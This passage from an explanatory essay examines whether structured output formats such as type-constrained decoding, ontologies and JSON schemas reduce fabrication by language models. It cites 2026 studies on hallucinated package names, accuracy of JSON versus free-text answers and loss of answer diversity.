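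Type rules can also act like required fields. In another of Mündler and colleagues' examples, a function searched for a number's largest divisor but returned nothing if the search failed. The decoder required the function to return a number, so the model added "return 1". The researchers consider this fallback correct, and here it probably is. In other programs, a made-up default could hide the lack of an answer.

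Unlike other outputs, code can be run. A test compares a program's behaviour with the expected result, roughly as a source check compares a triple with its source, and can find many of the errors that types let through. But tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to write down, and many programs have few tests or none.

Code also implies facts about the world, such as that the packages it imports exist. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports a test of 17 models on prompts that asked for code using nonexistent packages. The models treated the package as real on 94% of prompts for npm, the main JavaScript registry, and on 63% for Python's PyPI. The figures for the largest models were 87% and 50%. Looking the name up in the registry would expose the error, subject to the limits of closed lists discussed earlier. The TypeScript decoder would not help because it doesn't support imported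 packages.

### Open questions and long prose

Suppose someone asks why the dockers' strike in Port Ellis failed, and a model answers: "Mainly because the Harbour Board had already hired other crews, although the union's money would have run out by June anyway." The port ontology has no relation for any of these claims. Adding a "caused" relation would cover part of the answer, but not "mainly", the order of events or the claim about what would have happened otherwise.

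Each relation a developer adds to the ontology allows new false statements as well as true ones. If the ontology can express that the hired crews caused the failure, it can also express that the weather did. An ontology with enough relations for ordinary explanations would therefore exclude very few wrong ones.

Developers usually put the explanation in a text field, next to fields for things like dates and categories. The schema requires only that the field contain text, so a false sentence can pass. An ordinary schema also doesn't check whether the text agrees with the other fields. When Claude Haiku 4.5 left out the table of flights in Hoang's second study, its summary still gave the correct number of flights. A check for required fields would detect a missing table, but not a false summary accompanying a complete table.

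A fixed vocabulary suits some open questions, such as a request for the main facts about a person. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), three models listed facts from memory, either freely or with a fixed list of relations. The fixed lists consistently raised precision, which is the most direct evidence in their favour. GPT-5.4 reached its highest precision, 77.3%, with relations from Schema.org, a public vocabulary for describing things on web pages.

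But its recall under that schema was only 11.7%, which gives an F1 of 0.20, compared with 0.34 for the best open prompt. Dropping the list of relations restored much of the recall with a modest loss of precision. The list may have worked mainly by directing the model to common kinds of facts that it could recall reliably. About 23% of the remaining facts were still wrong, even though 98% to 99% of GPT-5.4's relations were on the list.

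Giving a model a source seems to help far more. In *ListQA* (2026), models answered factual questions with lists, first from memory and then with the relevant Wikipedia page, under the same formatting instructions. Every model improved greatly with the page, much more than with extra reasoning. Many open questions have no such page, because the answer either draws on many sources or is partly a matter of judgement.

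### Prose and structured answers to the same questions

No published test seems to count false statements in both prose and structured answers to the same answerable questions. The closest is probably *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), which includes 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Ten models answered in free text and in several formats. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models, with the JSON figures averaged over several prompts.

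| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.7 | 67.2 | 68.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.1 | 62.1 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58.1 | 59.3 | 56.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 53.7 | 49.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 52.0 | 44.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 40.6 | 33.0 | 30.3 |

JSON made almost no difference to the three commercial models, since a difference of two points is only four questions. The three open models did worse with JSON, although most of the differences on these questions were not statistically significant. None of these six models gained more than about two points. The largest gain among all ten models was 5.1 points, for SmolLM3 3B with enforcement, but its free-text score of 22.9% was below the 25% expected from guessing. These results therefore give little sign that structure makes answers more accurate. The questions also require both reasoning and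 knowledge, and the score depends only on the chosen letter, so a false statement in the explanation would not count.

Mathematics tests show a similar pattern, with larger losses for weaker models. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found no significant difference between JSON and free reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on hard problems, but Claude Haiku's score fell from 88.7% to 52.5% with JSON. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the loss in open models to asking for a format, but in Verma's tests asking did little harm, while enforcing the format lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 25 points. Letting models reason freely first avoids much of the problem. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), models that had already reasoned in prose gave final answers that were at least as accurate in JSON as in plain text.

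An output format can change a model's answers even to questions that have no wrong answer. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) tested requests such as "Name a tree", with the reply either as a plain word or in JSON. JSON made the models' answers more alike. When they could pick any word, the share choosing "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%. Claude Fable 5 named cerulean as a colour in none of its 20 plain replies and all 20 of its JSON replies. Enforcing the schema had almost no effect beyond that of asking for JSON.

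These answers are neither true nor false, so Parikh's results are not evidence about fabrication, but they do suggest that a model's behaviour in chat may be a poor guide to its behaviour in a pipeline. Usman's results on unanswerable questions support this more directly. The instruction not to infer people's feelings reduced fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%, but mostly failed when the schema had required fields.
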